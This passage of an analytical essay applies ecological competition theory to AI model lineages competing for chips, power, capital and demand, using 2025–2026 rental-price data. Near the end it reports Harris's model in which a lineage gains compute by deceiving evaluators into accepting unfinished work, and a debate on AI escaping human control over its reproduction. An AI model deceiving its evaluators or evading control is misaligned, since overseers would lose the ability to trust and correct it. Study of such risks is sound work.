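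The limiting input can therefore change as owners relieve one shortage and run into the next. In 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, blamed the shortage of AI chips on packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. By early 2026 memory was scarce. This matters for the R* rule because a competitor can take years to exclude a closely matched rival, and the limiting input may change before then.

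### Compute

Rental prices are the best evidence on compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month, reported that the hourly price of an NVIDIA H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected the price to fall, because NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips do the same computing more cheaply.

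Much of the pressure came from the growth of AI lineages. In one quarter Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion, and SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand for chips to the popularity of Anthropic's models, open models and AI-made images and video. As these lineages found more customers, the price rose for everyone who needed a new contract. Half the suppliers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

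Some posted prices did not reflect the shortage. In the price history on SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a broad index of H100 rents stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, even though on-demand chips, which customers rent without a long commitment, sold out in February. Suppliers change on-demand prices only occasionally and let the chips run out in the meantime. A lineage may therefore be unable to get chips at a price it could easily afford, which cannot happen in the break-even model.

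Supply was slow to respond, partly because memory was scarce. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned new installations. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, to last until at least the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis also describes tight capacity for the N3 process, which TSMC uses to make advanced processors.

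One-year H100 contracts typically cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April. Prices for shorter rentals, which are not directly comparable, kept rising into the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 price on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28 an hour on September 7, up 22 percent in a month. Ornn's price for the newer B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

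"Compute" covers many kinds of chip. On December 1, S&P Global's commodity-pricing business, Platts, began publishing 16 daily prices for chip rental, one for each combination of four NVIDIA chips, two kinds of rental and two units of measurement (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Still, buyers can partly substitute one chip for another. 정 attributes the September jump in H100 prices to companies that could not get enough newer chips and turned to the H100, which launched in 2022. Since a shortage of one chip raises the price of others, treating compute as a single resource is a reasonable approximation.

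Rents can also be compared with costs. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compiles figures on what owners of AI data centres earn under contracts of different lengths.

| Length of contract | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million |
| Three years | over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |
| For comparison: cost of building, spread over five years | $8.6 million to $11.4 million |

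A customer who wants compute for a few months pays roughly four times what it costs to build the capacity. Part of that premium covers the owner's risk that the chips will sit idle afterwards, but a gap this large would be hard to sustain if anyone could build capacity quickly. Five-year contracts earn much less per year, which suggests that both sides expect compute to become easier to get.

Compute may already be getting less scarce. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some startups committed to more compute than they could use. Parekh (2026), in the blog post *AI*, reports that SpaceX has cut the rent on its Blackwell chips by about 30 percent and that Anthropic has handed chips back. Restrictions on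 Chinese companies' access to NVIDIA chips abroad may free up more. However, 中财网 describes the fall in on-demand prices as small and one-off, and finds spot prices stable overall.

If the overhang grows until chips stand idle, more chips would no longer let lineages grow, and the limiting resource would be paid work instead of compute. For most of 2026 compute was limiting, and 中财网 reports that users were paying more for chips while the price of tokens fell. That squeeze first drives out the lineages with the lowest break-even compute price, which is the most they can pay for compute without losing money.

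### Energy

Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. Epoch AI models a US data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and puts its total cost at $8.5 billion a year. The equipment runs at 71 percent of its capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to its electricity use, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. These figures imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only 7 percent.

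AI is also not close to using up the world's electricity. The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice the 2025 amount but only about 3 percent of global demand.

Developers struggle to get a grid connection that delivers enough power to a particular site. The IEA reports that slow grid connections in the United States are pushing developers to build their own gas-fired power plants, though only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. To supply a data centre reliably, a plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70 percent in 2025, so building a private plant may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

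Power connections can be very scarce even when electricity is cheap, and waiting for one can cost far more than the electricity itself. A megawatt of rented capacity earns at least $9.7 million a year on Cape Fear Advisors' figures and uses about $0.6 million of electricity on Epoch AI's. An owner whose chips wait a year for power therefore loses revenue worth at least 16 times the annual electricity bill.

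Sources disagree about how serious the power shortage will become. A December 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and since mid-2024 the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months. But 吳 reports an estimate by 451 Research that the servers manufacturers expect to ship by the end of 2030 would need more than 60 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity, about twice the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025. 中财网 mentions a worry that chip production may outrun the space and power available to install the chips. Liu (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* that research firms at an industry forum in October listed power and slow construction among the main obstacles. The limiting resource could thus shift from chips to sites with power within a few years.

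### The gap in "Photons = Tokens"

In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) estimate that AI systems produced about a trillion tokens a day in mid-2024, or 125 for every person on Earth, and that the available energy could have supported 44,500 per person, about 356 times as many. From this gap they infer that the binding constraint was hardware deployment, not energy.

The higher figure is based on the electricity that AI used in the United States in 2024, about 65 terawatt-hours. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, that would be enough for 1.3 × 10^17 tokens a year, or 44,500 a day for each person in the world. But AI data centres actually consumed this electricity, so they must already have had the chips to use it. A lack of chips therefore cannot explain why it produced so few tokens.

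A trillion tokens a day at 0.0005 watt-hours each would use about 0.18 terawatt-hours a year, less than a third of one percent of the 65 terawatt-hours, so something else must account for the rest. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that training takes 30 to 40 percent of AI's electricity, and the measurements they cite for energy per token go up to 0.002 watt-hours, four times the value they use. Subtracting training's share and using the higher energy per token reduces the 44,500 to about 7,000, still far above 125.

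The token count probably explains much of the remaining difference. Some counts include only the tokens that models generate, while others also include input tokens, and companies disclose little. Litowitz and colleagues themselves cite an estimate of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day by mid-2025, which is 1,250 to 12,500 per person. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by about 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, so a tenfold or hundredfold rise in tokens within a year must come largely from greater efficiency or a different way of counting.

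Litowitz and colleagues could still be right that energy was not the limit in 2024. Their better evidence is that AI used only 1.6 percent of US electricity. By their assumptions, all the electricity generated in the country would have supported nearly 3 million tokens per person per day, which is closer to a true energy ceiling. Even this comparison leaves out grid connections, since spare capacity at a power station doesn't help a data centre that the grid cannot reach.

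### Capital

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that figure to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of them now invest more than the world does in producing oil and natural gas. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. It also projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

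According to the IEA, investment in data centres has grown too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets alone, so the pace of building will depend on financing conditions and the returns investors expect. If investors and lenders became more cautious, companies would build fewer data centres, even if chips and power were available.

Some borrowers already pay far more than others. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays 7 percent on most of its debt because its customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its newer bonds, which lack that backing, demand 15 to 16 percent.

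The difference in interest rates has a large effect on the price of compute. Repaying a $1,000 loan over five years takes about $244 a year at 7 percent interest and $298 at 15 percent, so a company that pays the higher rate has to recover 22 percent more each year for the same chips. By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would add only 7 percent to the cost of Epoch AI's model data centre.

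Much of the lending depends on guarantees from stronger companies. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* warns that if lenders keep insisting on backing from the largest cloud companies, they will run out of projects to finance once those companies can guarantee no more. NVIDIA has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, according to 中财网.

The leading developers seem to be in a better position. In August an Epoch AI newsletter used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute. The newsletter predates the rates that Rike and Buchanan described in November, but those rates applied to a much weaker borrower. Capital may therefore limit a small lineage while chips or power limit a large one. The R* rule assumes that every competitor faces the same level of the scarce resource, but lenders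 offer different terms to different borrowers.

### If money buys everything

One defence of the second step is that chips, memory and power connections all have a price, so a lineage with enough money can buy them all, which would make capital the only resource. This is largely true for a single lineage, since an owner who raises more money than its rivals can outbid them for chips and start more copies.

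Over a period too short to build anything, compute limits the lineages as a group, and money only determines how they divide it. Suppose every owner suddenly has twice as much money to spend on chip-hours, but the number of chips stays the same. The owners bid against one another until the price doubles, and each ends up with as much compute as before. If every owner instead received twice as many chips, and the power to run them, they could all run more copies.

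The market in early 2026 resembled the first case. Buyers offered more each month for one-year contracts, but the extra money could not increase the supply of memory chips because factories had no spare capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, rising prices made the shortage worse, because companies that rent out chips rushed to secure more hardware before prices rose further, which left less for everyone else.

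Over several years, money can pay for factories and power stations. Litowitz and colleagues recall a bet about how far such investment can relieve scarcity. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. All five fell, even though the world's population grew by more than 800 million. But the asset manager Jeremy Grantham later pointed out that if the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five.

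H100 rental prices followed a similar pattern over a shorter period. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts typically cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, before demand drove prices up again. Competition from newer chips probably explains part of the fall. When suppliers can expand as fast as investors will fund them, the price of compute stays near the cost of supplying it, and capital becomes the limit. Hanson's growth model, in which investors respond to strong demand by building more machine workers, describes roughly that situation. The argument that capital is the limiting resource therefore applies better over decades than over the term of the next contract.

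### Chips and power in nearly fixed proportions

A better argument for a single resource is that lineages use chips and power in a roughly fixed ratio. A GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts of capacity whichever company's model runs on it. If lineage A takes one chip-hour per unit of work and lineage B takes half a chip-hour, A also uses about 2 kilowatt-hours and B about 1. B needs half as much of each, so it ranks ahead of A whether chips or power is scarce. The same is true of high-bandwidth memory, which comes in the same package as the processor.

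Lineages that rent the same hardware therefore compete for time on powered chips. The price of that time rises whether the shortage is in memory factories, chip plants or grid connections. Treating these lineages as limited by a single resource is a fair approximation, even though the physical bottleneck keeps changing.

The proportions differ between generations of hardware. The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a new chip does 2.7 times as much computing per watt as one from three years earlier. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that computing per watt rises by about 43 percent a year.

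Old chips are still useful where power is plentiful and new chips are hard to get, as the September rush for H100s showed. Where power is scarce, each old chip takes up power capacity that a newer one would use better. Models also suit different hardware. SemiAnalysis notes that large models of a common design run best on the latest GB300 systems. A lineage that runs well on older chips could therefore have the advantage during a chip shortage and lose it during a power shortage. For lineages on different hardware, chips and power are separate resources, and the best competitor for one may not be the best for the other.

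## Several limiting resources: how many lineages could coexist

When chips and power are separate resources, each lineage has two R* values, so the R* rule does not necessarily give a single winner. Whether two lineages both survive depends on how much of each resource is available and in what proportions each lineage uses them.

### Tilman's two-resource graph

Tilman used the graph of zero-growth lines to work out the possible outcomes. For the diatoms *Asterionella* and *Cyclotella*, the horizontal axis shows the phosphate level in the water and the vertical axis shows the silicate level.

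Because both nutrients are essential, each species' zero-growth line, where its population holds steady, is L-shaped. At a loss rate of 0.25 a day, *Asterionella* needs 1.9 micromoles of silicate per litre, however much phosphate there is, so the horizontal part of its L lies at 1.9. The vertical part lies at its small phosphate requirement. *Cyclotella* needs more phosphate, 0.2 micromoles, but less silicate, so its L is lower and further to the right. The two lines cross at 0.2 phosphate and 1.9 silicate, the only levels at which both populations can hold steady.

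The supply point is where the levels of the two resources would settle if nothing consumed them. If it lies beyond a species' zero-growth line, the population grows and draws the levels down. They move in the direction of the species' consumption vector, an arrow whose slope is the ratio in which the species uses the two resources. The arrow is steep for *Asterionella*, which uses 87 units of silicate per unit of phosphate, and much flatter for *Cyclotella*, which uses 6.2. When a species lives alone, the levels move along its arrow until they reach its zero-growth line, where its consumption matches the fresh supply.

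Two populations together move the levels in a direction between their arrows. Suppose the supply point is 1.2 for phosphate and 31.9 for silicate. To hold the levels at the crossing point, the populations must use 1 unit of phosphate and 30 of silicate from each litre that flows in. *Asterionella* alone would use too much silicate for each unit of phosphate, and *Cyclotella* too little. But if *Asterionella* takes 29 percent of the phosphate and *Cyclotella* takes the rest, together they use 30 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate, and both persist.

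### Three conditions for stable coexistence

Two competitors can stably coexist on two essential resources if:

1. each has the lower R* for a different resource;
2. each consumes relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth;
3. the supply ratio, measured from the crossing point, lies between their consumption ratios.

If one competitor has the lower R* for both resources, it always wins.

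Stability depends on what each competitor consumes. If *Asterionella* becomes unusually numerous, it mainly uses up silicate, the resource that limits its own growth. *Cyclotella* suffers less because phosphate limits it, so the populations return to their earlier balance.

Suppose the consumption ratios were swapped, with *Asterionella* using 6.2 units of silicate per unit of phosphate and *Cyclotella* using 87. The zero-growth lines would still cross at the same point, but a large *Asterionella* population would push phosphate below 0.2 while most of the silicate was still in the water, and *Cyclotella* would die out. A large *Cyclotella* population would instead use up the silicate that *Asterionella* needs. Whichever species started far enough ahead would win. Tilman describes this excess use of a rival's limiting resource as hoarding, and suggests it may be an important competitive strategy.

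If the supply ratio is not between the two species' consumption ratios, one species excludes the other regardless of starting numbers. This can happen even when different resources limit the two species, because a species short of silicate may still keep phosphate below the level its rival needs. Two AI lineages with different bottlenecks therefore may not coexist.

### Compute and demand

Lineages A and B from the earlier example can coexist even if compute is the only scarce input. Per unit of work, A needs one chip-hour and $0.20 of other costs, while B needs half a chip-hour and $1.20 of other costs. Both break even when a chip-hour costs $2.00 and a unit of work sells for $2.20.

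The second limiting factor is demand. More orders let a lineage grow, and an order that one lineage fills is no longer available to the other. Suppose 100 chip-hours are available each day, and buyers want 150 units of work a day at $2.20 per unit. If A supplies 50 units and B supplies 100, each uses 50 chip-hours and breaks even, and together they fill all the orders.

The outcome changes with demand:

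| Units wanted per day at $2.20 | Supplied by A | Supplied by B | Price of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | all | none | below $2.20 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | $2.20 |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | $2.20 |
| 180 | 20 | 160 | $2.20 |
| Above 200 | none | all | above $2.20 |

When demand is below 100 units, A can fill every order by itself. The price of work then drops below $2.20, and at that price A can pay more than B for a chip-hour. When demand is above 200 units, even B cannot fill every order with 100 chip-hours. The price then stays above $2.20, and B outbids A.

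Between those limits, each lineage recovers if it becomes rare. If A shrinks, B takes over its chips and produces twice as much work with them. The extra work pushes the price below $2.20, which gives A the advantage. If B shrinks, total output falls, the price rises above $2.20, and B can outbid A again.

Tilman's condition on the supply ratio becomes a simple inequality:

0.5 < chip-hours available / units wanted at $2.20 < 1

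Both lineages survive only while the number of chip-hours available per unit demanded stays between what B needs to produce a unit and what A needs. At a demand of 150 units, this ratio is about 0.67. If the supply of chips doubled and demand stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 1.33 and B would disappear. If demand tripled instead, it would fall to 0.22 and A would disappear. Coexistence could therefore end because data centres grew faster or slower than the market for their work.

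Similar lineages can coexist over a narrower range of supply ratios. The range is fourteenfold for *Asterionella* and *Cyclotella* but only twofold for A and B. If B needed 0.9 chip-hours per unit, the two would coexist only if demand at the price where they tied was between 100 and 111 units.

The condition on consumption holds whenever both lineages pay the market price for compute. A uses twice as many chip-hours per unit as B, so a rise in the compute price raises its cost per unit twice as much. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) describes an ecological model with the same property, in which two competitors always reach a stable balance if the other two conditions hold. In the AI market, the property fails if a lineage has an old contract that fixes its compute price. Its growth then raises costs for its rivals but not for itself, so a head start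 can decide the winner.

### At most one competitor per limiting factor

Suppose a third lineage, C, tried to survive alongside A and B. To produce a unit, it needs three-quarters of a chip-hour and $0.90 of other costs. When a chip-hour costs $2.00, C spends $2.40 on each unit, so it cannot compete at $2.20.

If C's other costs were $0.60, a unit would cost it only $2.10, and C would expand. Its expansion would raise the price of compute and eliminate A. If buyers insisted on all 150 units, C would end up supplying 100 and B 50, with compute and work both priced at $2.40. At that compute price, A would need $2.60 for a unit. Two lineages would still survive, but they would be B and C instead of A and B.

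Each lineage breaks even only along one line in a graph of compute prices and work prices. Two lines usually cross, so two lineages can usually break even at the same prices, but a third can join them only if its line passes through exactly the same point. The same reasoning applies to any number of lineages and resources. Each lineage adds an equation and each resource adds only one unknown, so lineages that outnumber the resources usually can't all break even at once.

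Biologists took several decades to state this limit precisely. According to Armstrong and McGehee's *Competitive Exclusion* (1980), Vito Volterra was apparently the first to derive exclusion on a single resource from a mathematical model, in 1928. Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins extended this to several resources in 1964, arguing that it was "infinitely unlikely" for more species than resources to coexist at constant numbers. In 1970, Simon Levin replaced resources with the broader idea of limiting factors, which don't have to be consumed, so the price of work could count as one.

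Levin's proof assumed that each species' growth rate changes linearly with the limiting factors. Armstrong and McGehee showed that the result holds for steady states without this assumption. They also showed that with more species than factors, it is impossible, rather than "infinitely unlikely", for a community to have constant population sizes to which it returns after every small disturbance. However, more species than factors can sometimes coexist if their populations keep fluctuating.

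The number of limiting factors sets the maximum number of lineages that can coexist, but far fewer may survive. One lineage may be the best competitor for every resource, or the supplies may fall outside the range that allows coexistence. Cui and colleagues compare two kinds of supply for resources that can replace one another. If the resources reproduce, as prey do, communities generally have as many species as resources once supplies are large enough. If the resources flow in from outside, many combinations of supplies still leave fewer species than resources, however large the total supply becomes. Chips and power are closer to the second kind, since they do not reproduce by themselves.

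The limit on how many lineages can coexist is also hard to calculate in advance. Altieri (2025), in *Les Houches Lectures on Theoretical Ecology*, notes that ecologists struggle to determine how many niches an environment contains without counting the species that already occupy them. Counting AI companies would not establish the limit, because some of them may not survive.

### The cheapest production plan

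Economists reach a similar limit through linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints. Suppose one planner controls both A and B, has 100 chip-hours and must deliver 150 units. The chips are already paid for, so the planner tries to minimize the other costs.

Using only A would cost $30 and take 150 chip-hours, while using only B would cost $180 and take 75. The cheapest plan that fits within the available chip-hours is 50 units from A and 100 from B, which costs $130. The competing lineages reached the same division in the market.

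The plan has two binding constraints, meaning limits it reaches exactly: the number of chip-hours and the number of units due. A standard theorem of linear programming guarantees that, if a cheapest plan exists, at least one uses no more techniques than there are binding constraints. A planner with a hundred lineages available would therefore need at most two. If several lineages tie, the planner can use more, but the plan gets no cheaper.

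The planner's problem also gives the market prices. One more chip-hour would let the planner move two units from B to A and save $2.00, which is the market price of a chip-hour. One more unit of work would cost $2.20. Competing owners who know only their own costs and these prices would therefore arrive at the planner's division.

This comparison assumes that costs rise in proportion to output, so it leaves out the fixed cost of training. If each lineage in use also required an expensive training run, the cheapest plan might use only one, even with two binding constraints. Before training, B alone costs $180 and the mixture costs $130, so B alone is cheaper overall if training A costs more than $50.

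### When many competitors persist on a few resources

Some lakes and seas seem to exceed the limit, with a hundred or more species of plankton living on a handful of nutrients. *Metabolic Trade-Offs Promote Diversity in a Model Ecosystem* (Posfai, Taillefumier and Wingreen, 2017) offers one possible explanation. In its model, every species has the same total amount of enzymes, the proteins it uses to take up and process nutrients. Species differ only in how they divide this total among the nutrients. One may use most of its enzymes on a single nutrient, while another divides them evenly.

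With three nutrients, the way each species divides its budget can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and so can the mixture of nutrients in the supply. If the supply point lies inside a rubber band stretched around all the species' points, the populations adjust until no way of dividing the budget has an advantage, and any number of species can persist. In one simulation by Posfai and colleagues, all but one of the original species died out. When they added a species whose point stretched the band around the supply point, every species survived.

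A and B would have unlimited company under a similar trade-off. If C's other costs were exactly $0.70, a unit would cost it $2.20 when a chip-hour cost $2.00, and all three lineages would break even. So would any lineage that satisfied

other costs = $2.20 − ($2.00 × chip-hours per unit)

But nothing would hold the three at particular sizes. The same is true in Posfai and colleagues' model when there are more species than nutrients, because the final numbers depend on the starting numbers. The community as a whole recovers from a disturbance, but individual species may not return to their earlier numbers. The model is therefore compatible with Armstrong and McGehee's result, which concerns a single steady state that restores itself.

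The trade-off has to be almost perfect. If C's other costs were $0.71, it would be the most expensive of the three and would eventually disappear. At $0.69, it would displace A if buyers still wanted 150 units. Weiner, Posfai and Wingreen (2019), in *Spatial ecology of territorial populations*, found the same sensitivity in simulations of ten species competing for two nutrients. In well-mixed conditions, all ten survived when their enzyme budgets were equal, but only two survived when the budgets differed.

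Random births and deaths, together with a steady arrival of new species, let species coexist despite some inequality in their budgets or death rates. Posfai and colleagues estimate that the tolerable variation shrinks roughly as log(N)/N, where N is the total population, so it is about 3,300 times smaller in a population of a million than in a population of a hundred. Lineages with millions of copies could therefore coexist only if they differed very little in cost.

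Separate territories can also help species coexist. When Weiner and colleagues gave each population its own stretch of a ring, with nutrients spreading between neighbours, seven of the ten species survived if their budgets were unequal, compared with only three if their budgets were equal. Small differences in budget weakened the species that would otherwise have dominated the ring.

The shape of the trade-off matters as well. Caetano, Ispolatov and Doebeli (2021), in *Evolution of diversity in metabolic strategies*, replaced the fixed total with the rule

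a₁^γ + a₂^γ + a₃^γ = 1

where each a is a species' capacity to use one nutrient. When γ is 1, this is the strict trade-off again. When γ is 0.9, a species that divides its effort evenly has about 12 percent less total capacity than a specialist. The simulated population split into three specialists, one for each nutrient. When γ is 1.1, an even division gives about 10 percent more capacity than specialising, and a single generalist took over. Only the strict trade-off allowed more species than nutrients.

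If training an AI model on many kinds of work makes it better at each, one general-purpose lineage could win in markets that would otherwise support several specialists. If the skills instead compete for a limited training budget, specialists have a better chance. Neither case gives a reason to expect the exact balance that would let an unlimited number of lineages coexist. *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem*, a 2019 modelling paper, notes that even for microbes it is unclear how strict the trade-offs are.

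### Which factors could support more AI lineages

An additional factor raises the maximum number of lineages that can coexist only if it is limiting and the lineages use it in different proportions. Lineages on identical hardware use chips and power in the same proportion, so the two count as one factor.

Separate markets for different kinds of work are the most promising candidate. An order for translation is no use to a lineage that can only write programs, so each market has its own price and its own limit on demand. If all the markets share one supply of compute, the number of lineages that can coexist is at most the number of markets plus one. Each kind of work goes to the lineage that can do it most cheaply at the current compute price, and the extra lineage is possible because two can share one of the markets, as A and B do. The 12 categories of work in Demirer and colleagues' data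 would therefore allow up to 13 lineages. The actual number would be lower if one lineage were cheapest in several categories, or if the categories overlapped enough for buyers to treat them as one market.

Human checking could be another limiting resource. Suppose B's $1.20 of other costs includes $1.00 for three minutes of a checker's time, at $20 an hour. If B can hire as many checkers as it wants at that wage, checking is just a cost. But if only four hours of checking are available each day, B can supply at most 80 units. The remaining 60 chip-hours are too few for A to supply all of the other 70 units.

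C can now compete, even with its original $0.90 of other costs. If buyers will pay $3.00 for each of the 150 units, A supplies 30, B supplies 80 and C supplies 40. A chip-hour costs $2.80, checkers earn $28 an hour, and all three lineages break even. The shortage of checkers allows a third lineage to coexist because only B depends on them. If every lineage needed three minutes of checking per unit, the shortage would limit total output without giving any of them an advantage.

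Memory and arithmetic are less clearly separate. A model has to read its weights from memory to write each new token, so memory speed often limits how fast it writes. Processing a long document takes relatively more arithmetic. Lineages may therefore need the two in different proportions, but a customer who rents a whole chip pays for both, even if part of either sits idle. They become separate resources if owners can choose among chips with different balances of the two, or if data centres can combine jobs so that one uses the memory another leaves free.

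Different types of chip can partly replace one another, which makes them substitutable resources. Tilman found that two species that use perfect substitutes in proportion to what is available can coexist only at one exact supply ratio. Coexistence is easier if each species uses only the resource that currently gives it faster growth, but the number of species that specialise in this way still cannot exceed the number of resources. An owner who rents whichever chip is cheapest for a model behaves more like these specialists, so old and new chips could support different lineages.

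Power supplies in different regions might also count as separate resources. In Tilman's graph, five species can persist on two resources if the supply ratio varies from place to place, although no more than two can share any one spot. This requires that any species needing less of one resource than another species does also needs more of the other resource. AI lineages suited to older or newer hardware could divide regions similarly, depending on whether chips or power were scarcer in each. However, a data centre can often serve customers in another region. If lineages can move their work freely, a power shortage in one place raises the price of compute everywhere, and the regions act as a single market. Laws that require data to stay in a country would keep the regions more separate.

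Data is the weakest candidate for a limiting resource. Tilman's definition requires that a resource be consumed, and training a model on a public document leaves the document available to everyone else. Exclusive data can give its owner a lasting advantage, but it does not become scarcer as other lineages grow.

### How the level of supply changes the count

Digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, can evolve into several types when they compete for a mixture of resources. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues let such programs evolve in populations of fixed size. The environment was the same everywhere, so the programs could not specialize in different regions. They still diversified, because a type that used a neglected resource had an advantage while it was rare.

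The number of types was highest at an intermediate supply of resources. One likely reason for the decline at high supply is that an abundant resource no longer limits any type, so specialising in it brings little benefit. When resources are very scarce, the benefits of specialising may not outweigh its disadvantages. The decline at low supply is less certain. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* describes a later simulation in which the number of types was close to one at high supply, rose as supply fell, and did not drop again at the lowest levels.

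Both models suggest that abundance can reduce the number of competitors, and this also applies to A and B. If chips were so plentiful that some stood idle and compute cost almost nothing, demand would be the only limiting factor left. A would then spend about $0.20 per unit and B about $1.20, so B would disappear.

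## Where AI lineages depart from the rule's assumptions

The R* rule assumes that every competitor can reach the resource, that their traits stay fixed, and that the contest has enough time to finish. These assumptions can fail in the AI industry because, unlike in a chemostat, people decide which competitors get the resource. They choose which models run on which chips, sign contracts that tie up those chips for years, and often replace a model within months.

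### Who gives a lineage its compute

The argument starts from the claim that AI lineages grow by acquiring resources. Microbes take up nutrients themselves, but today's AI models get chips when a person or company supplies them. Harris (2026) builds a model on this difference in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, each AI program designs its own successors, while people decide how much computing power its descendants get. Harris calls that amount the program's fitness. People might base it on how well the program does a measurable task, or on their own judgement after talking to the program or testing its successors.

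A program's fitness doesn't settle how its descendants will do, because it may design successors that are much better or worse than itself. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has grown into Z(t) units of descendants after t generations, then

lineage exponent = the value that Z(t)^(1/t) approaches as t increases

Z multiplies in each generation by the descendants' average fitness, so its long-term growth depends on the geometric mean of those averages. Suppose one lineage always has an average fitness of 2, while another alternates between 3.5 and 1. Over two generations the first multiplies by 4 and the second by 3.5, even though the second has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.25. If they start at the same size, the first is almost 800 times as large as the second after 100 generations.

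Harris proves that a group of programs takes over, meaning that its share of the population approaches 100 percent, if its exponent is higher than that of all the other programs together. Some groups have no single exponent because their good and bad spells keep getting longer. In that case, a group takes over if its lowest long-run growth rate is higher than the others' highest. If only its highest rate is above their highest, its share repeatedly comes close to 100 percent, but the others may keep recovering.

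Nothing so far guarantees that fitness improves. Each program could design a slightly worse successor until fitness falls to zero. Harris rules this out with a condition called η-locking, which requires at least a fixed fraction, η, of every program's offspring to be copies that only ever produce identical copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level that any program can reach, and nearly all programs end up close to it. Locking is plausible for AI, since an owner can store a model's weights and run them again. But it doesn't determine how many lineages survive, because two locked lineages that share the top fitness would keep their shares forever.

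Takeover in this model is also milder than exclusion under the R* rule. A program's fitness doesn't depend on how many rivals it has, so no lineage makes compute scarcer for another. The losing lineage in the example still multiplies by 3.5 every two generations while its share falls towards zero, whereas under the R* rule its population would shrink.

In Harris's model, whichever lineage people reward wins. If they allocate compute by lowest cost per unit of work, the cheapest lineage wins. They could also protect a second lineage, for example by always sending it a fifth of the work in case the first one fails. Harris's theorems don't cover such a policy, because it would make a lineage's fitness depend on its share, but neither lineage would disappear while the policy lasted.

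People can also reward the wrong thing. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. If capability can contribute at most 3 and deception at most 1, average fitness under η-locking approaches 4, which requires the maximum of both. A lineage could gain compute partly by making unfinished work look finished. The result assumes that capability and deception evolve independently. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with automated tests, which would remove the reward for fooling people. Tests can still go wrong in other ways, as the token charge did in the arithmetic experiment.

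### Domesticated or feral

Harris assumes that people stay in charge of compute. *Evolvable AI*, a PNAS article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, considers what would happen if people lost control. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes.

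Their warning does not depend on AI becoming more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, unlike the traits farmers have bred into animals. Any imperfect control favours the systems that are best at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Because AI and people share resources, an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert some that people need to survive. The article recommends complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

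In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and a shorter letter to PNAS, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that AI is still domesticated. His argument builds on Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, which contrasts domesticated AI with AI that has gone feral. Müller and colleagues had objected that open models have no central breeder, since many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that dogs and crops never had one either. Thousands of people bred them for different purposes, which produced many varieties. He adds that even a criminal who adapts a model for fraud is selecting for something a person wants.

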